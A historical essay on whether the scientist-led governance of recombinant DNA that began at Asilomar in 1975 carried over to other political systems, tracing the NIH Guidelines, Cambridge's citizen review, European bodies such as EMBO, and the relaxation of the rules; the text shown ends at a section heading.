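# Can scientist-led governance of a new technology transfer across political systems?

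## What happened at Asilomar, and what it would mean for it to transfer

At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, about 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met for four days in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety rules for their own research. The rules covered work with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. Over the next sixteen months, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funded most of this work in the United States, turned the rules into detailed Guidelines. A committee made up almost entirely of scientists advised on the Guidelines and kept them up to date. Congress considered legislation but did not pass any.

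Under scientist-led governance, researchers write the rules for a technology and are mainly responsible for applying them, while the state funds or endorses them without legislating. Asilomar is the standard example. Cernea Clark (2025) notes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that people have asked whether they face "another Asilomar moment" over both gene editing and artificial intelligence. Asilomar is also a rare case in which many governments had to deal with the same technique at almost the same time. In his *Summary Statement* to a Senate subcommittee (1977), Donald Fredrickson, then the NIH's director, listed western Europe, eastern Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan as places where the research was under way. These countries had very different political systems, and each had to decide whose rules its laboratories would follow.

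### What the biologists feared

The method depends on restriction enzymes, proteins that cut DNA at particular points. In 1972 researchers in California found that one of these enzymes leaves "sticky" ends, so any two pieces cut with it will join. A biologist can then splice a foreign gene into a vector, often a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry outside their chromosome), and put the vector into a host cell, which copies the gene as it multiplies. The usual host was K-12, a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli*.

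Biologists found *E. coli* convenient because they knew it so well, but its use was worrying because other strains live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A bacterium given a gene for a toxin or antibiotic resistance, or a gene from a tumour virus, might escape inside a laboratory worker and pass that gene on. Nobody had seen this happen or could estimate how likely it was.

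The first alarm came in 1971, over an experiment that Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned to object, and that autumn Berg shelved the step that would have put SV40 genes into *E. coli*. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) is the fullest account of these years. It is an insider's history, but it draws on the conference tapes and on interviews with participants, including dissenters. Fredrickson adds that many molecular biologists using the new tool had little training in handling dangerous microbes, and often did not know how infections spread.

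### From a letter to a conference

In June 1973, at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual research meeting in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, described joining two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics. Two younger researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of the NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for a discussion of the hazards. The next morning the participants took about half an hour to vote for a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, the private body that advises the American government on science. In the letter, which *Science* printed that September, Singer and Söll warned that hybrid molecules might be dangerous to laboratory workers and the public, and asked for a committee to study the problem. The Academy put Berg in charge of it.

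Berg's committee went further than a study. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists throughout the world to put off two kinds of experiment:

- Type 1 would build new plasmids that could bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production to bacterial strains without them, or that combined resistances to medically useful antibiotics in ways not found in nature.
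- Type 2 would link DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

The eleven signatories also urged care in joining animal DNA to bacterial vectors, asked the NIH to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early the next year. They conceded that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The request carried no penalty, but everyone complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Two of the signatories, Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford, applied for a patent on the technique in the same year, so there was some financial interest even then.

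The meeting ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had final approval of the guest list, which included about 90 Americans and 60 scientists from twelve other countries, including five scientists from the Soviet Union. Nobody attended as a delegate of an organisation. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

According to Fredrickson, the scientists did not agree easily. A working group on plasmids proposed an elaborate scheme of restrictions, and Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate from Stanford, feared that it would become law. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, asked the group's members to raise their hands if they had experience with epidemic pathogens, and they sheepishly admitted to very little. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium ended. The solution came largely from Sydney Brenner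 of Cambridge, England, who led a session on biological containment, which meant breeding bacteria and vectors so weak that they would die outside the laboratory. This would supplement physical containment, which relies on sealed cabinets, filtered air and careful habits.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists about negligence suits and workers' compensation, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might gain authority over their experiments. According to Fredrickson, the listeners resolved to close ranks. The organisers wrote through the night, and at noon the next day Berg called for a show of hands on a provisional statement. Four or five people voted against it, including Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. A spokesman for the Soviet scientists then said that the scientific community could still be united in a politically divided world.

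*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommends matching containment to the estimated risk, on a scale of minimal, low, moderate and high. Standards should start strict and loosen as knowledge improves, and scientists should postpone a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or with toxin genes. The organisers asked individual scientists to follow these proposals until national bodies had drawn up their own codes. They expected other countries to take over the matter, and a British working party had already reported.

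### The Guidelines and the people who ran them

The day after the conference, the new NIH Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. It then spent more than a year on a permanent version, which Fredrickson issued on 23 June 1976. These NIH Guidelines were stricter than what the conference had agreed on, as the National Institutes of Health (1976) acknowledged in announcing them.

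Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines for Recombinant* DNA research, explained the system to working biologists. It has two scales. Physical containment runs from P1, which is ordinary good laboratory practice, through P2 and P3, which add safety cabinets, restricted access and lowered air pressure, to P4, an isolated facility for the most dangerous work. Biological containment runs from EK1, the standard K-12 strain with existing vectors, to EK2, a version that its makers have deliberately weakened and tested in the laboratory. EK3 is an EK2 system that has also passed tests in animals. Every experiment gets a level on both scales. For "shotgun" experiments, in which a biologist clones a mixture of fragments from a whole organism without knowing what each one does, the requirements included these:

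| Source of the DNA | Physical level | Biological level |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-hazard bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 | EK1 |
| Plants | P2 | EK1 |
| Birds | P3 | EK2 |
| Primates | P4, or P3 | EK2 with P4, EK3 with P3 |

Primate DNA ranked highest because its genes might work in humans and because primate tissue may carry viruses that infect humans. In early 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could work with primate DNA. The Guidelines also barred some experiments, such as cloning genes for the most potent toxins, and prohibited any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

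Singer's list of the advisory committee shows that scientists and physicians held authority. They made up thirteen of its fourteen members, and the other was a professor of public affairs. Eight of the fourteen are on Fredrickson's list of Asilomar attendees, including Waclaw Szybalski, who had voted against the statement there. The NIH heard from outsiders in February 1976, when it convened a second committee with advisers on law, ethics and consumer affairs. That committee gave advice on a text the scientists had drafted.

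NIH enforced the Guidelines through its power to withhold research grants. Applicants had to estimate the hazards and specify the containment, their institutions had to certify the facilities, and NIH reviewers checked both along with the science. Several other federal agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the Department of Defense, applied the Guidelines to their own grantees. NIH had no such power over firms that took none of its money. Teichmann (1983), in *Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research*, found that the few companies in the field had mostly followed the rules voluntarily, but the compliance of so few companies is weak evidence of what a large industry would have done.

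The NIH wanted the rules to spread abroad. It sent them to the science attachés of foreign embassies in Washington. On the day the rules were released, the NIH official in charge of them left for Geneva to brief the World Health Organization, and was also due to meet the European Molecular Biology Organization and British officials. Teichmann notes that by the 1980 version, the rules also bound NIH-funded research abroad unless the host country had its own.

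### Cambridge and Congress

On the day Fredrickson released the Guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened a public hearing on whether Harvard should be allowed to build a laboratory for the riskier experiments. Some Harvard biologists opposed the laboratory. So did the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who disliked the university and warned of a Frankenstein crawling out of the building. After a second hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 work, according to *Current Opinion*, published by the activist scientists' group Science for the People. The council later extended the moratorium by three months.

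The council also wanted a review board. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) records that the city manager considered and rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. The manager instead chose ordinary residents, including a clerk, a physician and a nun who worked as a hospital nurse. None of the members had done biological research. They met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, like a jury. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper that revisited the dispute in 2026, reports that they agreed unanimously that the research should proceed under safety rules adapted from the NIH's. In 1977 the council made these rules law, with compulsory training, a safety manual for each institution and a city biohazards committee to oversee the work. Vellucci's amendment for a complete ban failed. Eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws.

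The residents of Cambridge therefore accepted most of what the scientists had written, but changed who had the right to approve it and whether it was legally binding. This separation between the content of the rules and the authority behind them matters a good deal for whether scientist-led governance can transfer.

In Washington, the demand for a law came partly from the NIH. Fredrickson testified in April 1977 that a committee of federal agencies had reviewed the existing statutes, found no combination that would clearly cover all recombinant DNA research, and agreed that new legislation was necessary. The committee recommended registering projects and licensing laboratories. Senator Edward Kennedy, who had complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy in private, sponsored a tougher version. His bill would have created an eleven-member national commission, with six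 seats going to people other than biologists, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. The commission could have sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

Researchers' support for federal legislation depended on its terms. In the spring of 1977, many urged Congress to pass uniform national rules because local disputes like the one in Cambridge were holding up their work. They then fought the Senate bill. Harvard lobbied for a clause that would let federal standards override local ones. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* recounts that the university withdrew its support from a House bill after an amendment weakened that language.

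Teichmann counts sixteen bills in 1977, none of which became law. The exact number is uncertain, because a footnote in the same article gives fifteen for the whole of 1977 to 1981. He blames the failure on lobbying by drug manufacturers, patent lawyers, and scientists afraid of losing the American lead, and on some legislators' belief that older laws would do for now. The patent lawyers' role is doubtful, because the Supreme Court ruling he says they hoped to exploit came only in 1980. New evidence probably also helped defeat the bills, since scientists meeting at Falmouth in 1977 dismissed the fear that K-12 could become a dangerous gut pathogen.

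By the end of 1977, the American system already combined several forms of governance. Scientists had drafted the rules, a public funder enforced them on its grantees, and companies complied voluntarily. The Cambridge city council had made the same rules legally binding in the city, and lobbying had helped prevent a federal statute. Anyone copying "Asilomar" would have had to decide which of these parts to copy.

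### Three readings of the same event

Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, told a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at the same site in 2025 that there are three competing accounts of the conference. Some see it as a model of ethical self-government, others as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elitist attempt to escape regulation.

The case for seeing Asilomar as responsible restraint is that scientists stopped work they were eager to do, because of a hazard nobody had demonstrated, and then bound themselves to conditions. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025*, an essay from August 2026, emphasizes the form of the commitment. The 1975 statement was a promise by the people who would have to keep it, so the NIH had something definite to turn into rules. The 2025 meeting produced 27 "entreaties" asking other people to act, and a regulator could do much less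 with those. However, the 1975 promise was fairly easy to police, because only a handful of laboratories could do the experiments and their leaders mostly knew each other.

During the conference, Watson and Cohen were already close to thinking the alarm was needless, and later events have tended to support them. The feared hazards have not appeared in the decades since, and the NIH began to relax its rules substantially at the end of 1978. The scientists' caution may even have created fear. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write the city's rules for private laboratories, recalls that people took the scientists' pause as an admission of guilt. Fredrickson replies that nobody may judge the conference by what biologists learned afterwards, which seems right about the 1975 decision itself. Caution also seems to have done less harm than this reading implies. *Asilomar Goes Underground*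 (Scheffler 2025) argues from the history of greater Boston that local regulation enabled the biotechnology industry there rather than hindering research.

The way the meeting was run is good evidence for the charge that the biologists wanted to keep outsiders away. Berg chose the guests. An open letter from Science for the People, which called for public participation and doubted that molecular biologists could regulate themselves wisely, got no formal discussion. The lawyers' warnings made the scientists hurry to finish before someone else stepped in. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, accepts that self-regulation can win public acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a while, but argues that it has eventually bred distrust. Shobita Parthasarathy, in the Ford School of Public Policy's *Viewing Asilomar from the Global South*, objects that the conference reinforced the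 idea that only technical experts should guide the rules and that physical risk should be the main concern. Deliberate misuse was also off the agenda. States dealt with it separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, took effect a month after the conference.

This last reading fits the meeting itself better than what followed. Little more than two years later, a city council had temporarily stopped experiments and the NIH's own director was asking for a statute. If Asilomar was a bid to keep outsiders away, it succeeded only at the federal level, after a long fight.

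Expectations for other countries depend on which reading is right. If the arrangement rested on biologists' professional conscience, it could work wherever biologists shared that conscience, whatever the form of government. If it depended on politicians eventually leaving the matter to scientists, it should fail where politicians would not do so. Historians have been slow to test this. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) note in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that the international side of the conference has received little attention.

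### What would count as transfer

Transfer means that another country adopts such an arrangement. Cambridge shows why it should be judged separately at three levels rather than with a single yes or no. The first is the technical rules, which cover the classes of experiment, the containment levels and the bans. The second is who decides, meaning who sits on the body that interprets and changes those rules, and whether researchers can be outvoted on it. The third is legal force, which ranges from a request, through a condition on grants, to a statute. A country might copy the American containment tables almost word for word and still give its own scientists very little of the authority that American scientists had.

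A country can respond to the arrangement in four ways. It *adopted* the arrangement if it took it over largely whole, with researchers in charge and no special law. It *adapted* the arrangement if it kept the approach but changed who made the decisions, as Britain did in 1976 when it seated trade unionists and public representatives beside scientists on its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group. It *resisted* the arrangement if opponents blocked or stalled it, and *replaced* it if a statute superseded it. A country can do more than one of these over time.

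Three conditions are the leading candidates for explaining the differences: public trust, a low industry stake, and weak mass politics. Public trust would matter because rules that scientists write for themselves need citizens who believe what scientists tell them about risk. If neither firms nor the scientists tied to them stood to gain or lose much money from the rules, restraint would cost them little, and few people could ignore the conditions attached to research funding. If mass politics were weak, parties, unions, movements, courts and voters would leave the decision to experts.

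## Surveys and archives: how far the rules spread, and who carried them

By 1979 most countries where biologists worked with recombinant DNA had rules for it, and most of those rules came from American or British documents. Two surveys from the period show how far the documents had spread.

The Committee on Genetic Experimentation (COGENE) carried out the earlier survey. It sent questionnaires to all member countries of its parent body, the International Council of Scientific Unions, a federation of international scientific unions and national academies. Stanley Cohen, the Stanford biologist who had voted against the Asilomar statement, ran the working group on guidelines. According to Teichmann's summary of the results COGENE published in April 1979, the committee found at least 367 projects in 155 laboratories in 15 countries. Of the seventeen countries with guidelines, five had written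 their own and twelve had worked from the American or British rules. The guidelines were voluntary in four countries, enforceable through research funds in eight, and enforceable by law in two.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that scientist-led governance transferred well. Most of the countries with any means of enforcement relied on control of funding, as the NIH did, and only two had used the law.

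Russell's (1984) doctoral thesis, *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, was broader in scope, listing 32 countries that by July 1979 had their own guidelines or were using another country's. Russell drew on a fuller COGENE report from 1980 and a 1977 report by a committee of American federal agencies. Most countries had reacted quickly to the Berg letter and the Asilomar conference, usually by setting up a central advisory committee. Most enforced their rules through research funding, which often left industry to comply voluntarily. Many governments considered a new law but rejected it or could not get the interested parties to agree. Russell thought legislation often seemed too inflexible when views of the risk kept changing.

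He distinguished five types of response but did not assign each country to one, so the examples here are the closest fits among his country entries.

| Type of response | Example |
|---|---|
| The American package as a whole, with most responsibility left to local institutions | Switzerland |
| The British package as a whole, with a strong central committee | Denmark |
| American rules, applied by a committee like Britain's GMAG | Sweden by 1980 |
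| A combination of American and British rules | Australia |
| A home-grown system, sometimes after a period of borrowing | Canada |

Countries with similar containment rules distributed authority very differently. Sweden, like Cambridge, Massachusetts, separated the technical rules from the question of who decides. It applied the NIH's rules through a committee that included members of parliament, trade unionists and industry representatives. Canada's central committee had five lay members and four scientists, only one of whom used the technique, so researchers could easily lose a vote. Norway used the American rules under a committee of six scientists, a lawyer and an artist. Hungary used them too, but its committee consisted entirely of scientists and its rules had legal force.

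Russell's typology has no category for countries that passed a special statute. Such laws were still rare when he wrote, so the typology describes how countries first reacted and cannot show what approach they eventually took.

### What the counts leave out

COGENE's counts of four voluntary systems, eight that relied on funding and two with legal force cover only fourteen of the seventeen countries. The figure for legal force also looks low, because Russell's entries describe legally enforceable guidelines in the Soviet Union and Hungary, fines for violations in Czechoslovakia, and compulsory rules in East Germany. Some of these may have come into force after COGENE's first count.

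The total depends on what counts as having guidelines. COGENE counted 17 countries and Russell counted 32, for nearly the same date. Russell's list is generous, since it includes India and Iran even though his own entries report no guidelines in use in either. Ireland was still preparing its rules in May 1978, and Austria had an advisory group but apparently no recombinant DNA research. Teichmann and Russell also disagree about Sweden. Teichmann writes that the only activity there was a general committee on toxicity, while Russell describes an eleven-member committee on recombinant DNA and a legal duty to submit experiments for approval. Russell is probably right, because Teichmann relied on a 1977 article.

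A count of countries also gives the same weight to places with very different amounts of research. The United States, Britain and Japan together had 130 laboratories in 1980, about half the total in Russell's table. At least fifteen of the other countries had five or fewer. Finland had three laboratories and a national committee of twenty-seven people. Such a country could adopt the NIH Guidelines easily, because hardly anyone would have to change what they were doing. Its decision is therefore weak evidence that the arrangement would have kept working there with dozens of laboratories and an industry.

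The surveys mainly record what rules countries had on paper. Much of the information must have come from the academies and research councils that ran the rules, and they had little reason to report that the rules were failing. For example, Russell's evidence that Ireland's voluntary register worked is a statement by the chairman of the Irish committee. Hungary had arranged for central monitoring of its high-containment laboratories, but no such laboratory was operating there by 1980. Israel and Italy are both listed as having rules, yet the same American scientist went to each to carry out recombinant DNA experiments on human beings. Those experiments violated the NIH Guidelines, which were meant to apply to American institutions abroad as well. And because so many countries copied the same two texts, the 32 countries are not independent cases.

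COGENE was not neutral either. John Kendrew, a British molecular biologist who was the council's secretary general, told Russell in an interview that he had "really stimulated" the council to set up a group on recombinant DNA. Until recently he had held the same post at the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), whose members wanted to use the technique. Russell quotes another scholar, Edward Yoxen, who judged that COGENE became in effect "a pressure group for minimal regulation". Its conference at Wye College in Kent in April 1979 supports that description. Three of the 143 people who attended were journalists, and the organisers had first tried to exclude the press entirely. Most of the scientists who doubted that the work was safe were absent. Donna Haber, of a British trade union for technical staff, told the conference that such a meeting was no way to reassure the public. Even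 Kendrew thought the Americans there had tried to "steam roller" the British into accepting weaker rules.

The people who counted the rules belonged to the same circle as those who had spread them. This doesn't mean that COGENE miscounted, but the surveys contain little information about how that circle worked.

### EMBO's committee

For western Europe, the best evidence comes from archives. Cassata and de Chadarevian used EMBO's minutes and letters, and interviews the historian Charles Weiner recorded in the 1970s, to reconstruct what EMBO did after Asilomar.

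EMBO began in 1964 as a private association, which the two historians describe as a club of "self-appointed elite scientists". In 1969, twelve western European countries signed a treaty under which their governments paid for EMBO's fellowships and courses through an intergovernmental body, the European Molecular Biology Conference, but left EMBO to run them. EMBO therefore had public money and regular access to officials, while its members still chose who could join.

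Its purpose was to close the gap with American molecular biology and to stop European talent from leaving, so the American call for a moratorium in 1974 caused alarm. Charles Weissmann, who ran a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled hearing a colleague complain that the Americans were setting up a "closed shop". The colleague suspected that the Americans, who had their first results, would probably carry on while asking everyone else to stop. Weissmann and the Swedish virologist Lennart Philipson heard about the Berg letter before it was published. In June 1974, they and ten other scientists wrote to Kendrew, asking EMBO for safety recommendations and for a special laboratory where Europeans could do risky experiments. Kendrew hesitated over the cost. Weissmann replied that a "fairly small group of colleagues" had banned experiments of great interest and left Europeans with no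 way to do them.

They eventually got the laboratory, at the new European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg. The 1975 plan was for a separate building of about 400 square metres, costing 1.7 million marks (about $690,000). The rules loosened so quickly that the laboratory was soon obsolete.

EMBO's safety committee mattered more. EMBO had co-sponsored Asilomar, and more than half of the thirty-five Europeans there were members. In July 1975 its delegates reported to the governments and asked for a standing committee on recombinant DNA. Britain agreed on condition that the committee deal only with technical matters and leave regulation and legislation to national governments. EMBO's council approved the committee's terms on 17 January 1976. Its members were scientists who had been at Asilomar, including Weissmann, Philipson, Sydney Brenner and Ephraim Anderson, an expert on gut infections.

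The committee first met on 14 and 15 February 1976, in a hotel at Heathrow Airport. It proposed that western Europe, apart from Britain, should use the NIH Guidelines, which were then four months from publication. It reasoned that all estimates of the risk were guesswork, so Europeans had no better evidence for writing their own rules, and the American rules were at least consistent. Hans Zachau of Munich argued, in a passage that the committee dropped from its final minutes, that European countries could not arrive at rules substantially different from the American ones. The committee also regarded the NIH Guidelines as the strictest rules that the evidence could justify.

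This advice could reach governments by several routes. Many members of the EMBO committee that wrote it also sat on their own countries' national committees, where they could help consider it. John Tooze, EMBO's executive secretary, was the best connected. By Russell's account, he was also secretary of COGENE, worked in the secretariat of the European Science Foundation and sat on its committee on recombinant DNA. Smaller countries wanted the help. In April 1976 the Dutch asked for EMBO's opinion on an experiment in Amsterdam, and Tooze warned his colleagues that their credibility in the Netherlands would depend on the answer.

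Intergovernmental bodies, which might have played this part, were slower. Martin Kaplan, an official at the World Health Organization (WHO), tried to get an invitation to Asilomar, but Berg turned him down because he thought the organisation too bureaucratic. The WHO later sponsored training and discussions of laboratory safety but, as Teichmann points out, never issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research.

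Europeans also influenced the American rules. Tooze and Brenner attended meetings of the NIH's advisory committee in 1975, including the December meeting in La Jolla, California, where the committee settled the main classes of experiment. A few days after the Heathrow meeting, Weissmann wrote to a deputy director of the NIH that EMBO would consider any further tightening "unwarranted". In April 1976 the journalist Nicholas Wade described EMBO's influence on the American rules as a kind of "veto power". Speakers at the Cambridge hearings that summer quoted Wade's article at length to complain that Europeans had shaped the Guidelines.

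"Veto" seems too strong, because EMBO had no vote at the NIH and the Guidelines were still stricter than what Asilomar had agreed on. The Europeans implicitly warned that if the NIH went much further, Europe might not follow, and American laboratories would lose ground. Cassata and de Chadarevian conclude that EMBO did influence the final drafting. The letter they cite is good evidence of what EMBO wanted, but weaker evidence that the NIH would otherwise have written something tougher.

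### The rival that preferred the British code

In the summer of 1976 a British working party published a different model. It required stricter physical containment than the NIH rules, gave less detail about weakened bacteria, and required experiments to be submitted one by one to GMAG, a national body of scientists and non-scientists. European governments could now choose between two sets of rules, and two organisations wanted to advise them.

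The European Science Foundation was the other one. Its members were research councils and academies from eighteen countries, so it was closer to governments than EMBO was. Its working group of twenty-one biologists, physicists and lawyers recommended the British code, and the foundation's assembly agreed in October 1976. Russell gives the group's reasons. The British code covered every laboratory, whoever paid for it. It relied more on physical containment, which biologists had long used, than on weakened bacteria, which were new. It was flexible, because GMAG could set the conditions for each experiment. The group also believed that other European countries would, like Britain, have laws that could support such a code.

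The point about coverage was serious because the threat of losing funding, which backed the American rules, did not apply to private firms. EMBO's committee compared the two systems in detail and left each country to choose, rather than taking the same side.

EMBO then tried to take the lead. Arthur Rörsch, the secretary general of the intergovernmental conference that financed EMBO, proposed making EMBO's committee the main European advisory body on recombinant DNA. Britain objected because it favoured the foundation and regarded the committee as a source of technical knowledge, and the governments postponed the proposal. In January 1977 the foundation set up its own liaison committee, with representatives from EMBO, the NIH and Canada, and EMBO became its technical adviser.

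The foundation formally won this contest, but the American rules did better in the end. Denmark started with the British code, and Yugoslavia said that it had followed the foundation's advice. Sweden also planned to use the British code, but by 1980 it had switched to the revised American rules, which were by then less strict. The foundation itself came to favour the revised American rules but did not recommend them, because it had decided that no single set could suit such different political situations.

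EMBO and the foundation agreed that countries should not mix the two systems, and the foundation feared that they would take the weaker requirements from each. Yet mixing was common enough for Russell to treat it as a separate type, and Belgium, France, West Germany and East Germany all drew on both texts. The scientists' network spread the texts very effectively, but it could not determine how each country would use them.

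### Loosening the rules on viral DNA

The rules on cloning viral DNA show in more detail how the network operated. Virologists badly wanted to use the new technique, because copying pieces of a tumour virus in bacteria would let them study its genes separately. The 1976 Guidelines made this very difficult, and some of the experiments required one of the few P4 laboratories.

EMBO's scientists thought the NIH had the risk backwards. As Tooze explained their argument in EMBO's own history, virologists who work with complete virus particles are handling the most dangerous form of the material, because viruses evolved to infect cells. The same DNA in a plasmid inside a laboratory strain of *E. coli* lacks the particle's means of entering an animal's cells, and a fragment of the DNA should be safer still. On this view, the Guidelines obstructed the safer method while virologists went on using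 the riskier one.

In November 1977 EMBO's committee called for a significant relaxation of the rules on *E. coli* K-12. It criticised the treatment of viral DNA in particular and asked for an international group of virologists to look at the question. France was already moving the same way, and by December its control commission had guidelines with general containment conditions much like those EMBO recommended. EMBO's committee and the French commission both approved an experiment by Pierre Tiollais and Philipson, who was a member of the EMBO committee. They would clone fragments of adenovirus, a common human virus, in a P3 laboratory, using bacteria and vectors from the Pasteur Institute in Paris. The same experiment would have needed a P4 laboratory in the United States.

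Cassata and de Chadarevian present the French guidelines as a result of EMBO's call for relaxation, but the dates make this doubtful. Russell reports that the French issued their draft in June 1977, five months before the call. EMBO's committee had discussed French guidelines that May, and it discussed the draft again in November. The French and EMBO scientists probably influenced each other, as one would expect with so many of the same people involved.

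The NIH received the French draft before its public hearings of 16 and 17 December 1977 on revising the Guidelines. Tooze went to Washington for the hearings and later recalled saying there that the rules on viruses were "nonsense". He also spoke about competition, and the New York Times reported a British scientist's statement that Europeans had already begun experiments that the American rules still prevented. Tooze remembered being surprised when the NIH suggested a workshop in Britain to settle the matter. But according to the archival account, he had proposed a joint review himself and the NIH accepted.

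The workshop took place at Ascot, near London, from 27 to 29 January 1978, although EMBO's history gives a date in March. Tooze organised it with Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe, NIH scientists who were doing experiments on the risks of recombinant DNA. They brought together virologists from the United States and six European countries. GMAG, which had trade unionists and public representatives among its members, received no official invitation, even though the meeting was in England. The virologists concluded that cloning viral DNA was no more dangerous than handling the virus or its DNA directly, and usually less dangerous. They recommended much lower containment for experiments with most viruses.

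In May the European Science Foundation's liaison committee endorsed the Ascot conclusions. *Nature* then reported, wrongly, that the NIH was trying to mislead the Europeans about its plans. Tooze called the article "stupid and destructive" and pressed the foundation's president to correct the record. He added that the NIH had been more open with the committee than almost any European equivalent of GMAG. The foundation's secretary general wrote to complain, and *Nature* printed the letter in July.

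The NIH issued its revised Guidelines in December 1978, with the Ascot recommendations almost unchanged. The new text also suggested a shift in the burden of proof to people who wanted special precautions. EMBO's committee welcomed the revision the same month and recommended it as the new framework for western Europe.

Europeans had pointed to looser practice in Europe when they asked the NIH to relax its rules. Once the NIH had done so, EMBO cited the American revision as a reason for European governments to relax theirs. Each side could tell its own authorities that the other was getting ahead, and this helped loosen the rules on both sides. The virologists had a good scientific case, and the hazards they discounted have not appeared. But the fear of falling behind would have given scientists a motive to press for weaker rules even if the danger had been real.

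### The polyoma experiment

EMBO's committee had also planned to test the risk directly. At its first meeting in February 1976, it proposed creating the kind of organism that people feared and seeing whether it made mice ill. Biologists would join DNA from polyoma, a tumour virus that infects mice, to a plasmid, put the plasmid into *E. coli*, and introduce the bacteria into the mice. If the bacteria could pass on a working virus, the mice should become infected.

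Weissmann proposed the study with Ken Murray of Edinburgh. They expected to need as many as a thousand mice over several months. GMAG had to approve the plan, and the animal work took place at Porton Down, a British government site long associated with biological warfare research. Russell gives the containment as Category IV, the highest British level, though Tooze remembered it as Category 3. The preparations and experiments took about two years.

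In 1979, the team published results from tests on mouse cells grown in culture. All the recombinant molecules were less infective than polyoma DNA alone, most of them significantly. In a similar study, Mark Israel and colleagues built plasmids that carried the complete viral DNA, which could therefore cause an infection in principle. They gave mice either the plasmids or live bacteria containing them, by feeding and by injection. Neither the intact plasmids nor the bacteria infected the mice by either route.

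This was a demanding test of one fear, because the experimenters used a whole viral genome and an animal known to be susceptible to it, and injection gave the bacteria a much better chance than a laboratory accident would. It did not address other fears, such as the spread of antibiotic resistance or toxin genes, and a single mouse virus could not settle the question for every virus that infects humans. Later experience has been reassuring on the wider question. Talbot still described the risks as hypothetical in 1983, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*.

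The committee was not neutral about the experiment. According to the archival study, it intended from the start both to identify real risks and to reduce regulation. The result is more credible because GMAG, which had no such aim, was involved, and because the two studies agree. However, the results were published in 1979, after the virologists had met at Ascot in January 1978 and the NIH had revised its Guidelines that December. Progress reports had reached EMBO's committee before publication, but the rules on viral DNA changed mainly because experts found the biological argument convincing, and the published results supported a decision that they had already made.

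### Opposition to national laws

EMBO's committee met again in Geneva in February 1980 and could now cite the polyoma results. It called for "a radical simplification" of the guidelines, which would separate the great majority of experiments from the very few that might still be hazardous. It supported France and Switzerland in relaxing their rules to match the American ones, and worried that the Dutch were being too strict. It advised against a new British method of estimating risk, even though Brenner, a former member of the committee, had devised it. West Germany and Denmark were considering legislation on recombinant DNA research. The committee opposed new national laws of this kind because, it said, stricter rules in Europe would put European molecular biologists "at a disadvantage".

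Four years earlier, governments had accepted the committee on the understanding that it would stay out of regulation and legislation. Now it was advising on whether West Germany should have a law. The committee presented its answer as scientific advice, and some of it was, since a special statute would be hard to justify on safety grounds if the risk from most experiments was negligible. But laboratory results could not show who should have the power to make that judgment, or whether private firms should have to obey the rules. The committee's members also had a stake in those questions, because many of them wanted to do the experiments themselves.

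The scientists had few organised opponents at the international level. Russell found that environmental groups and other critics could be loud within a country but had little contact across borders. American campaigners rarely worked with European ones. The scientists already had joint workshops, shared committees and long friendships, so when the rules came under review they could agree on a position and repeat it in several capitals. This helps to explain why containment tables became so similar while national committees remained so different. The scientists dealt with the tables largely among themselves, but the make-up of a national committee was a matter for ministers, unions and parliaments, who had their own views about who should sit on it.

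The archives explain western Europe much better than the rest of the world. Hungary and Poland used the American rules although neither belonged to EMBO. Mexico also adopted them, and Russell notes that many of its scientists had trained in the United States. The American and British documents were widely read, so a national committee could borrow from them without outside persuasion. In these countries, as in western Europe, scientists were usually the first to read the rules and recommend them. They had a strong interest in being allowed to do the same experiments as their competitors, and the American rules gave them a way to begin.

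Parliaments were harder for EMBO to persuade than committees of fellow biologists. West Germany and Denmark both eventually passed laws on genetic engineering despite its advice.

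## Britain and the United States compared: the same science under different authority

By 1978 about fifty American and forty-five British laboratories were using recombinant DNA. The science was nearly the same in both countries, and biologists worried about the same experiments. Sydney Brenner and others advised on the rules in both. But a British biologist had to submit each experiment to a committee on which scientists were a minority, and might then have to show the laboratory to a government inspector. An American biologist answered mainly to other scientists.

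### Two reports and a smallpox outbreak

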